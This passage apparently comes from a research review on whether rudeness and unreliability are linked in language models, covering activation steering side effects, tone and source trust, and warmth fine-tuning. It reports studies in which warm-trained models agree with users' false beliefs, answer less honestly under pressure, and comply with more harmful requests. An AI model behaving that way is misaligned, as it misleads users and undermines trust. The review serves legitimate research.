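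The early vectors also only roughly resemble those from the end of pretraining, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. In OLMo-3, impoliteness vectors steer the final chat model only from about halfway through pretraining, an exception to the paper's general conclusion that vectors from early pretraining still work. None of the impoliteness vectors from the first 1.25 trillion tokens had a significant effect on the chat model. The vector from 2.97 trillion tokens raised impoliteness by 6.3 points, and the one from the end of pretraining raised it by 9.6.

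### How much rudeness overlaps with other traits

Moskvoretskii and colleagues plotted all the vectors in two dimensions and found that those for evil and impoliteness moved in parallel during training. They suggest that the model's representations of the two may be intertwined. This is fairly weak evidence, because two points can move in parallel at any distance from each other, and a two-dimensional plot loses most of the detail of a space with thousands of dimensions. The prompts also make some overlap likely. The evil Alex chooses his words to wound people, so his continuations should contain a good deal of rudeness.

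The study also provides a standard for judging similarities between traits. The researchers extracted the evil vector in three ways, using descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. Each vector made the model more evil, mostly even in the other two formats, yet the cosines between them were all below 0.5. The prompt format evidently has a large influence on the direction. Vectors for two different traits extracted from the same kind of prompt could therefore look more alike than two vectors for the same trait extracted from different kinds. The similarity of 0.751 between "calm" and "dependable" in *PERSONA* is higher than any between the three evil vectors, though the two studies are not directly comparable.

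Zeng and colleagues come closest to testing rudeness and truthfulness together. Impoliteness and hallucination were both among the five most steerable of their 53 traits in the model Qwen3-8B. The researchers also added two vectors at once, at full strength, for every pair of 19 general traits, including impoliteness with hallucination. They called a combination constructive if both traits stayed strong, dominant if one stayed strong while the other fell by more than 20 points, and destructive if both fell by more than 20.

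| Type of pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits present by default | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One present by default, one only after steering | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Both present only after steering | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Impoliteness and hallucination belong in the bottom row, where the three outcomes are about equally common. But we could not tell even from the result for this pair whether the two traits share a direction. The sum of two vectors of equal length is 1.4 times as long as either one if they are perpendicular, and twice as long if they are identical. If the traits overlapped, adding their vectors would therefore steer the model more strongly, which might garble the text and lower both scores. So a destructive outcome could mean either that the traits conflict or that they are nearly the same.

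A better test would add only the impoliteness vector and score hallucination, then add only the hallucination vector and score impoliteness. It would also need to check the claims against the facts, since a judge model's score for a hallucinating persona is not quite the same as an error rate. The vectors already exist, so the experiment would take little work.

### Steering against bias

*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that Siu and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, measures how steering one behaviour changes others. It covers nine groups of behaviour with 18 datasets. They used it to compare five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

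| Method | How it finds a direction | How it changes the activations |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference of averages | Removes the direction at every layer |
| ACE | Difference of averages | Resets the direction to its average level in the contrasting examples |
| CAA | Difference of averages, on multiple-choice prompts | Adds the direction at one layer, after the user's instruction |
| PCA | Line of greatest variation among the examples | Adds the direction at one layer, at every token |
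| LAT | Line of greatest variation among differences between random pairs | Adds directions at several layers, at every token |

For each method, the researchers tried a range of layers and, if the method's strength was adjustable, a range of strengths. They discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, then kept the one that most improved the target behaviour.

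The target closest to civility is bias, measured with ToxiGen and BBQ. ToxiGen tests whether a model agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups, and BBQ is a multiple-choice test of stereotyping. Neither measures how rudely the model writes. A model that politely agreed with a toxic statement would do worse on ToxiGen than one that rejected it and insulted the user. ToxiGen also partly measures accuracy, because some toxic statements are false claims about a group.

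The measures of truthfulness also combine different kinds of test. One group, hallucination, includes factual questions drawn from Wikipedia and questions about a supplied document. For some of the documents, the right answer is whatever the text says, even if it contradicts what the model learned in training. By that standard, a model given the civil Insider text should answer that all eight cables snapped. Another group combines TruthfulQA, in which the model chooses between a true statement and a plausible false one, with Sneaking, which tests whether the model changes somebody's meaning when asked to rephrase their opinion.

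To see how the root-mean-square measure of entanglement used by Siu and colleagues works, suppose that steering against bias changes four other scores by −6, +2, 0 and 0 points. The squares are 36, 4, 0 and 0, which average 10, so the entanglement is √10, or about 3.2 points. This measure cannot distinguish harm from benefit, so the paper also splits it:

$$\text{Entanglement}^2 = \text{Harm}^2 + \text{Benefit}^2$$

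In the example, harm is √(36/4) = 3 and benefit is √(4/4) = 1. The harmful share is 9/10, or 90%. The next table gives the paper's results in percentage points, combining all five methods and three models.

| Steering against | Side effect on | Entanglement | Harm | Benefit | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Hallucination | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 52% |
| Bias | TruthfulQA and Sneaking | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 76% |
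| Bias | Reasoning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 85% |
| Hallucination | Bias | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 83% |
| Hallucination | TruthfulQA and Sneaking | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 61% |
| Hallucination | Reasoning | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 91% |

Steering against bias did about as much harm as good on hallucination, and more harm than good on TruthfulQA and Sneaking. Steering against hallucination mostly made bias worse. These results count against a strong version of the idea that models have a single property of "good text", at least for bias. If models had such a property, steering against bias should also have reduced hallucination, and most of the side effects should have been benefits.

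These results are much weaker evidence against a modest link, because steering barely changed bias itself. Even the successful methods closed less than 20% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For a model that started at 80%, that is a gain of less than 4 points. If half of that gain carried over to truthfulness, the change would be less than 2 points, which would be easy to miss among side effects of 2 or 3 points in both directions.

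Some of the entanglement is probably noise, because squaring the changes makes random ups and downs add up instead of cancelling out. The Sneaking test has only 110 prompts, so if steering flipped the verdict on a random 10% of them, the score would typically move by about 3 points. The same rate of random flips on the 790 TruthfulQA questions would move that score by about 1 point. Together, these changes would produce an entanglement of about 2.3, compared with the 3.1 in the table. But random flips should be harmful only about half the time, so the harmful share of 76% suggests that steering against bias also did some real damage.

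The effects also varied widely between models, which the pooled figures don't show. Steering against bias changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma and Qwen. Even with conditional steering, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble those for the target behaviour, Siu and colleagues found that Qwen became much worse at noticing contradictions in a document. Steering models to stop refusing harmful requests had larger side effects than either of these interventions, mostly on social behaviours such as sycophancy.

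### Steering against hallucination

The clearest conflict between truthfulness and toxicity in *SteeringSafety* comes from Llama-3.1-8B. With the conditional method, steering the model to stay faithful to documents made it far more biased on ToxiGen. It also refused fewer harmful requests and made worse moral judgements. One possible reason is that the document tests reward accepting what the prompt says, and a model more inclined to do so might also agree more readily with a toxic statement. In that case, the two behaviours would share a tendency to accept the prompt rather than a basis in truthfulness or civility. Siu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

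*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger side effect, this time on responses to harmful requests. Preventative steering is a technique for when developers have to fine-tune a model on data that may teach it an unwanted trait, such as hallucination. They add the persona vector for that trait to the model's activations during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the model's weights.

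The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate, applying the vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured attack success, the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model complied with.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
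| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Attack success fell much further than hallucination did. Most of the drop in attack success came at steering strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points within each series, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. A developer who checked only capability, coherence and the target trait would have missed the change in attack success.

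The vector may have influenced refusals less directly than it appears from these numbers. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have caused much of the damage to refusals. Without steering, Llama's attack success was 61% after training on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after similar training on sycophancy data. As Tang and colleagues point out, much of the vector's effect may have been to offset this damage. The results also come from single runs without confidence intervals, and they improved less on XSTest, another benchmark of unsafe requests, where the two Qwen models still complied with 25% to 43% of requests at high steering strengths.

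If hallucination and harmful compliance do share a feature, it could be a general willingness to answer. Training a model to invent facts also trains it not to say "I don't know", which may make it less likely to say "I won't help with that". This would explain why the training damaged refusals, even if accuracy and tone are not linked. It would also fit the smaller effects of steering against sycophancy. After that steering, attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9% in Llama, fell from 20% to 14% in the smaller Qwen model and did not change in the larger one.

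### Shared features or crude interventions?

Steering one behaviour could change another for at least two reasons. The model may use some of the same features for both, or the intervention may be so crude that it disturbs many things at once.

Siu and colleagues suggest a version of the first explanation called superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a model had to represent rudeness, an outlet's record and whether a text is in French in only two dimensions. If the three directions were evenly spaced, they would be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5 between each pair. Adding one unit of rudeness would then lower the readings for the outlet's record and for French by half a unit each, even though French has nothing to do with rudeness.

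They call this a candidate hypothesis and give three reasons for caution. To establish it, researchers would have to isolate the overlapping features behind each side effect and show that the steering direction contains them, which they can't yet do by measuring activations. The theory of superposition also comes from toy models. Finally, other explanations fit the data. For example, each method may pick up a different amount of irrelevant variation along with its target.

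Even if superposition were the cause, the entanglement would differ from the kind that a correlation between rude and unreliable text could produce. Overlap caused by a lack of space could link rudeness to almost anything, and the links could differ from model to model. A link learned from web text should have the same sign in most models, since they train on similar text. The side effects in *SteeringSafety* look more like overlap from a lack of space, because they differed between models. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The side effects also depended on the steering method. Steering Llama against errors on the Wikipedia questions reduced its errors about documents with PCA but increased them with CAA.

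There is more direct evidence that crude interventions cause the damage, because researchers have steered more precisely and seen less of it. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied six persona vectors, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination but not impoliteness. The usual method adds the vector to a layer's running total, which also carries information about facts, places and everything else the model has computed. The researchers found that three attention heads in one layer contributed most to the personas. Steering only those heads still produced the traits, with much less loss of coherence. Their coherence score also penalises hallucination, so some of the damage they avoided may have been false claims.

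The result doesn't rule out shared features. The same few attention heads contributed strongly to all six personas, so evil and hallucination evidently depend on some of the same heads. But a head can add many different vectors to the residual stream, so two traits can depend on the same heads without sharing a direction.

Izawa and colleagues also found that MMLU scores barely changed even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. The drop was within half a point for every trait except hallucination. So small changes in multiple-choice scores, such as those for reasoning in *SteeringSafety*, are not good evidence that steering did little damage to the model's output. The audit by Tang and colleagues is less open to this objection because they also measured coherence.

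Steering a model along a random or shuffled direction can also change its behavior. In control experiments by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, such directions lowered the sycophancy score in eight of ten cases. When they steered OLMo-3 toward evil, coherence averaged only between 56 and 72 out of 100, depending on how they had extracted the vector. Text that garbled would probably contain more false claims whatever trait they were steering toward.

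Crude interventions therefore seem the better explanation for most side effects measured so far, though shared features may account for some. One could test this for rudeness and truthfulness by comparing the usual method with steering only the relevant heads, at strengths that make the model equally rude. If the narrower method produced fewer factual errors, the crudeness of the usual method would explain the extra ones. If the narrower method still produced more errors than steering along random directions at the same strength, that would be better evidence that the model uses some of the same features for rudeness and inaccuracy.

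## Does rude wording make a text seem less reliable to a model?

The most direct test would be to show a model the same claim with and without insults and ask how reliable each version is. The closest published experiments vary something related, such as how neutral a web page sounds or how rudely the user asks a question. So far, they provide little evidence that models treat a text as less reliable because it is rude.

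### How rudeness affects human readers

People seem to trust a message less when it is rude. *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* tested this by adding either five misspellings or five phrases in capitals to statements about multiple sclerosis. Both lowered readers' trust. Readers perceive text in capitals as strongly uncivil, so the "ALL EIGHT" that opens the rude Insider text would probably lower trust similarly. But the capitals tended to lower trust less than the misspellings, which suggest carelessness rather than rudeness.

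People who trust a message less may still take its claims into account. In *Do the right thing*, an experiment with 610 participants, corrections of misinformation on social media reduced false beliefs whether their tone was uncivil, affirming or neutral. The corrections supplied credible information, which may have mattered more than their tone.

Rudeness may make some speakers more persuasive. In *The Dr. House Effect* (2026), Garcia-Marques, Silva and colleagues ran three experiments, with 96, 91 and 78 participants, in which an expert or a non-expert recommended skincare politely or impolitely. The impolite expert was more persuasive than the polite one by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. This evidence is fairly thin, partly because the third experiment's p-value of 0.040 appears to be one-sided, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. The messages also made different arguments,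 so tone was not the only difference between them. The polite one said that beautiful skin makes us feel good about ourselves, while the impolite one said that being ugly is no excuse for neglecting your skin.

In the third experiment, participants also rated how biased the speaker seemed. They rated the rude non-expert as more biased than the polite one (3.55 against 2.08), but tone made no clear difference to their ratings of the expert. Sensible readers should use tone in roughly this way, relying on it more when they have less other information about the source.

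### When is tone reasonable evidence?

A hypothetical example shows how much tone should matter. Suppose half of all messages about the bridge come from careful sources, which are right 90% of the time, and half from careless ones, which are right 50% of the time. Careful sources are rude in 10% of their messages and careless ones in 20%, but each source's rude messages are as accurate as its civil ones. The correlation between rudeness and carelessness is then 0.14, a little above the 0.10 that Mosleh and colleagues found for tweets.

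Out of 200 messages, 10 are rude and come from careful sources, while 20 are rude and come from careless ones. A rude message of unknown origin therefore has a one in three chance of coming from a careful source, and the chance that it is right is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.9+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.5\approx 0.63.$$

The same calculation for civil messages, of which 90 come from careful sources and 80 from careless ones, gives 0.71.

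| What the reader knows about the source | Rude message is right | Civil message is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 71% |
| It is careful | 90% | 90% |
| It is careless | 50% | 50% |

So a model that trusted an anonymous message 8 points less because it was rude would be using the evidence correctly. It would be an error to deduct 40 points, or to keep deducting 8 after learning that the source is careful, because tone in this example matters only as a clue to the source. Real sources may be less accurate when they are angry, which would justify some deduction even for a known source. But tone should never change the model's answer about whether a text cites page 4 of a report, since the model can check the text itself.

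### Evidence in a neutral or sarcastic tone

An early experiment suggested that the style of a text has little effect on whether a model adopts its answer. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer. A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model's answer matched the passage's.

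The researchers then had another model rewrite the passages and compared the effect of each change with that of adding "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Making a passage sound more objective or adding scientific references left its win rate unchanged or lowered it. Opening the passage with a sentence saying that it was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The five models tested included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, and newer models may behave differently.

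This does not prove that tone is irrelevant. An objective rewrite may hedge more, which would weaken its support for "yes". *MillStone* (2025) warns that the prompts may have strongly biased the answers. It also cites work by Aggarwal and colleagues in which adding statistics and quotations to a page raised its rank in model-powered search, so sourcing cues can matter in other tasks. Ordinary web pages also contain few insults, so a neutral rewrite would mostly have removed enthusiasm or advocacy. An easy way to test rudeness directly would be to replace the baseline's courteous "Thanks for reading!" with an insult of the same length.

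Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to the win rates. A model could therefore rate the rude Courier text as untrustworthy and still repeat its figures. An experiment on tone needs to measure both the model's assessment of a text and whether it uses the text's claims.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Reading with Intent*, came closer to varying rudeness. They had models rewrite about 371,000 Wikipedia passages in 11 tones, including anger, disgust and condescension. But they report tone's effect on answer accuracy only for sarcasm. The table averages their results for four models, two Llama 2 and two Qwen2, answering factual questions from retrieved passages.

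| Passages given to the model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% |
| Sarcastic, with the same facts | 46.1% |
| Sarcastic, then rewritten neutrally | 48.9% |

Sarcasm lowered scores by 1.4 points, and the neutral rewrite raised them by 2.8. Since the rewrite did better than the original passages, it must have done more than remove the sarcasm. Perhaps it also made the text simpler. The 1.4-point drop may have little to do with trust, because sarcastic writers say the opposite of what they mean and the models may have misunderstood the passages.

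Reichman and colleagues also built two sets of passages in which all the falsified passages were sarcastic. Sarcasm was therefore evidence of falsehood, and a model that used it should have become less accurate when the researchers rewrote the passages without it. Average accuracy changed by less than half a point in both sets, though individual models varied more. In one set, the smaller Llama 2 model lost 3.1 points and the larger one gained 4.5. The result suggests that these models made little use of sarcasm as a sign of falsehood, but the system also labelled each passage with its tone. If those labels survived the rewriting, the models could still tell which passages had been sarcastic.

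### False claims in nineteen wordings

In a larger experiment, Du, Wastl and colleagues (*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, July 2026) replaced 3,462 facts with false alternatives and phrased each falsehood in 19 ways. Before asking a model about the capital of France, for example, they might tell it that the capital is London. They counted the model as persuaded only if it then said that London was the capital and that Paris was not. They analysed 16 models with up to 30 billion parameters, and tested each only on facts it had already answered correctly.

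Seven of the wordings differed in tone. Three of these persuaded models significantly more than the average wording:

- Formal language, such as "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London."
- Emotional appeals, such as "Just accept the goddamn truth that London is the capital of France!"
- Language for addressing a child, such as "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London."

The success of formal language fits the idea that models associate a careful style with reliability. The other two results are evidence against it, since one example swears and the other is patronising. If models strongly associated rudeness with falsehood, one would expect the swearing to make the claim less persuasive. Casual wording, such as "London's totally France's capital, duh", made no significant difference.

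But the experiment measures compliance as well as belief. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also persuaded models more than average, and a model that then answers "London" may be accepting the premise without believing it. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" also worked well. "Just accept the goddamn truth" is a command too, and that may explain its success better than the swearing does. None of the 19 categories consists of insults. The claims also came from the user, and chat models learn to accommodate users, so the same words in a retrieved document might have less effect.

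The effect of a style may also depend on who uses it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) attributed empty but impressive-sounding statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. Human participants found the scientist more credible, even when the statements were in New Age language (4.34 against 3.69). The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format. When the researchers replaced the New Age language with equally empty physics vocabulary, the models' ratings of the spiritual leader fell sharply. The ratings seem to have depended on whether the wording suited the speaker.

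If models judge tone in the same way, an insult might lower the Courier's credibility more than the Insider's, because readers expect careful writing from the Courier. Some of that extra drop could be reasonable, since a rude article under a sober newspaper's name is more likely to be a forgery. The example with careful and careless sources assumed that the reader knew for certain where the message came from. Experimenters would have to attribute texts that insult readers to both outlets and compare the drops in credibility to separate this effect from a general penalty for rudeness.

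### Programs that detect misinformation by style

Some automatic detectors of false news use tone by design. *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes style-based methods, which analyse features of the language, from knowledge-based methods, which compare claims with reliable references. Other methods use information about the source or how a story spreads. A purely style-based detector that had learned to flag insults and capitals would flag the rude Courier text and pass the civil Insider text. Rewriting the Insider's story soberly should make it harder for such a detector to catch, while a knowledge-based method should still detect that eight snapped cables contradict the inspection report.

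Style can indicate how accurate a text is without involving rudeness. Srba and colleagues describe an analysis by Grieve and Woodfield of articles by Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who fabricated stories. His false articles were less dense in information and written less confidently than his real ones. Both kinds appeared in the same newspaper, so the outlet's reputation cannot explain the difference. One reporter is a small sample, but a detector that learned this pattern would be responding to a lack of facts, and the civil Insider text lacks them too.

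Even a system that checks claims against evidence can be affected by wording, because it has to find the evidence first. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) used language models to rewrite claims with persuasive techniques, then measured how much of the relevant evidence appeared in the top five search results. On two collections of claims, this share fell by 16 to 17 percentage points for a keyword search and by 8 to 12 points for a search that compares meanings. The rewritten claims presumably shared fewer words with the evidence.

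Persuasive rewriting differs from adding or removing insults, but the same problem could affect a test of rudeness. If a fact-checking model made more mistakes on rude claims, the cause might be a failed search for evidence rather than the model treating rude sources as less reliable. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to supply the evidence directly in one condition and let the model search for it in another.

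### When the user is rude

Several studies between December 2025 and July 2026 varied the user's tone rather than the source's. They added a sentence before an exam question and measured whether the model still answered correctly. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared plain questions with ones that began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" or "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout answered 1,446 multiple-choice questions in six subjects, ten times each.

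Of the 54 comparisons between tones within a subject, four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about three. The largest difference was 3.2 points, between Llama's results on neutral and very rude philosophy questions. Rude prompts did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that included them and better in five, which suggests a small real effect. But each rude result appears in two of those comparisons, so the count exaggerates how consistent the evidence is.

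Larger effects have not been stable. In a preliminary test with 50 questions, Dobariya and Kumar found that ChatGPT-4o scored 84.8% with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones, a difference of two questions. When they repeated the test in February 2026, the scores were 82.6% and 82.2%. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) then tested seven tones, from flattery to threats, on 570 questions, asking four models to answer with a single letter. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, July 2026) used the same questions with new opening sentences of similar length and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The ranges below are the gaps in accuracy between the best and worst tones, in percentage points.

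| Model | Range, letter only | Best / worst tone | Range, step by step | Best / worst tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2.1 | Neutral / threatening | 1.2 | Rude / neutral |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | 11.1 | Neutral / threatening | 0.8 | Very rude / polite |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | Threatening / neutral | 2.5 | Neutral / rude |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | Polite / flattering | 3.0 | Neutral / rude |

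Between the two experiments, the neutral tone went from best to worst for ChatGPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two large ranges shrank to 3 points or less. Reasoning step by step may have made the models less sensitive to tone, but the opening sentences changed too.

Most of these effects are statistically significant, but for three of the four models, the tests treat the ten runs as the data points. They can show that a difference recurs when the model answers the same 570 questions again, but not that it would appear with other questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 1.3-point range in the first experiment amounts to seven or eight questions. Flash Lite gave the same answers on every run, so Dobariya and Kumar tested it across questions instead. Compared with neutral prompts, very rude ones lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points, and flattery lowered it most, by 10.4 points.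 Both differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rude version in the July experiment also changed the task. It told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, even though another instruction asked for its reasoning. Flash Lite answered 25 questions correctly with the neutral version but incorrectly with the rude one. In about 20 of these, it chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut. A polite request to hurry might have had the same effect.

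In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish for qualities such as coherence, readability and lack of toxicity, but not for accuracy. They report that politeness can improve quality by up to 11%, though the best tone varied with the model and the language. Averaging their English scores across the models gives 0.60 for both polite styles, 0.60 and 0.61 for the two impolite ones, and 0.63 for plain commands such as "Explain quantum entanglement."

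These studies provide only indirect evidence about whether models treat rude sources as less reliable. A user who rudely asks a question about anatomy hasn't made a claim about anatomy, so the model has no claim to assess. The user's rudeness also isn't evidence about which answer is right.

A model may have learned from web text to expect false claims after a rude opening. If this tendency were strong in finished chat models, rude prompts should lower accuracy in most of them. In the July experiment, however, the rude prompt produced the highest accuracy of the seven prompts for ChatGPT-4o and the lowest for both Gemini models. This is modest evidence against a strong effect, although training as a chatbot may have suppressed a tendency that the model learned earlier.

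A closer test would keep the user's question neutral and put the rudeness in the evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) compares types of source, such as newspapers, government bodies and social media, by giving a model conflicting facts that are equally plausible, so that content alone doesn't favour either answer. This design could be adapted to study tone by showing the model a rude message reporting two corroded cables and a civil message reporting three, then swapping the numbers and the order. If the model usually gave the number from the civil message, tone would be affecting which source it relied on. Attributing both messages to the same careful outlet would then show whether the effect persisted when tone should no longer matter.

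## Does training a model's tone change its honesty, and does the reverse happen?

In the best-known experiment on this question, training models to be warmer made them less accurate, although a later study attributed much of the loss to fine-tuning itself. In the other direction, training a model to give wrong advice can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. But these models can give terrible advice politely, so a malicious answer isn't necessarily a rude one.

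### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives the full instructions. GPT-4o had to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and write like a close friend, while keeping every fact and adding little length. For example, "Two of the eight cables are corroded" might become "I know this is worrying, but we're only talking about two of the eight cables."

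The researchers fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o. They then tested each model on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions, and disinformation, including conspiracy theories. The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were higher by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge, 5.4 on disinformation, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describe the worst-affected models and conditions.

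The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several different regressions, so small differences between the rows mean little.

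Most of the errors are failures of accuracy, but some look more like dishonesty in the MASK benchmark's sense. A model that names Paris when nobody suggests an answer, but agrees with a user who thinks the capital of France is London, evidently has the right answer available. The additional gap of about 4 points after a user states a wrong belief probably consists mostly of such errors.

One sample answer from the warm Mistral model combines a friendly tone with a false claim. When the researchers asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the model apologised for an earlier mix-up, thanked the user for pointing it out and named John Swinney. The right answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

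Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and their scores on standard knowledge and mathematics benchmarks barely changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after they adjusted for length.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same conversations, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, significantly so in 79% of conditions. According to their preprint, they made the cold replies by stripping the warmth from the warm ones. If so, any factual mistakes introduced by the warm rewrite should be in both sets, so they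 can't explain why only the warm models got worse.

### Was warmth the cause?

The cold models show that fine-tuning does not always reduce accuracy, but the cold replies also differed from ordinary ones. In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*) added the missing control by training on the original replies with their tone unchanged. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models of about 8 billion parameters. They also made a warm version of the replies and an "adaptive" version whose tone depended on the subject.

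The next table gives the change in accuracy from the original models, in percentage points. The averages over the three models are calculated from the scores Shi and colleagues report.

| Test | Unedited replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

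The models lost about 6 points whichever version they were trained on. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift: the training conversations differ too much from the test questions. When the models were trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, warm replies barely lowered scores on these three benchmarks.

This is a serious objection, but both studies could be right about their own models. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold comparison only on models of 32 billion parameters or more, while Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on ten times as many conversations. Fine-tuning in any style may damage small models, while in larger ones the warmth itself may cause damage. Also, two of the three tests in the table are multiple-choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found the damage in open-ended answers. Training the larger models on unedited replies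 and asking them the same open-ended questions would settle most of the disagreement.

Some evidence comes from prompts, which involve no training, so distribution shift can't explain it. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every answer, its TriviaQA score fell from 73% to 62%. Telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the loss. But the scoring required a match with the reference answer, so it may have marked down some chatty answers that contained the right name. Ibrahim and colleagues also found losses from warm prompts, but these were smaller and less consistent than the losses from training.

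Shi and colleagues also measured honesty, using MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The table gives the percentage of honest responses.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 31 | 68 |
| Chats, unedited | 34 | 63 | 42 |
| Chats, warm | 42 | 65 | 57 |
| Chats, adaptive | 70 | 68 | 72 |
| Test-like examples, warm | 27 | 22 | 55 |
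| Test-like examples, adaptive | 42 | 51 | 62 |

The warm models were less honest than the adaptive ones in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. With only 125 test cases, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the smallest gaps could be noise, but the overall pattern probably isn't. Warm training on test-like examples also made all three models less honest than they were originally, even though it hardly affected their accuracy.

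Training on warm chats, however, left all three models more honest than training on unedited ones, so it is too simple to say that warmth made them dishonest. The adaptive data also trained more than tone, because the test-like set used a firm style for prompts that invite sycophancy and so gave the model practice in disagreeing. The evidence best supports the view that warmth is harmful when the right answer requires contradicting somebody.

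### What a single feature would predict

If a model had one feature for both civility and reliability, its accuracy should have risen when it was made warmer and fallen when it was made colder. Ibrahim and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Shi and colleagues found that warmth made little difference to accuracy, which doesn't fit the prediction either.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may come from human conversation, in which people soften hard truths and tell white lies to stay on good terms. Web text may therefore contain two opposite correlations, since ruder news sites tend to be less accurate, while the kinder reply in a conversation may be less frank. A model that learned both would need to represent more than a single scale from rude and false to polite and true.

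The experiments don't rule out a narrower link between insults and falsehood. Neither the warm nor the cold replies contained insults. A reply such as "Bridge shut. Two cables corroded. Use Station Road." is cold by the researchers' definition, but it isn't rude. If a model had a feature that distinguished insults from ordinary manners and linked insults to falsehood, warmth training might barely have changed it. Testing this would require training a model on replies that are rude but accurate.

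### Training a model to swear

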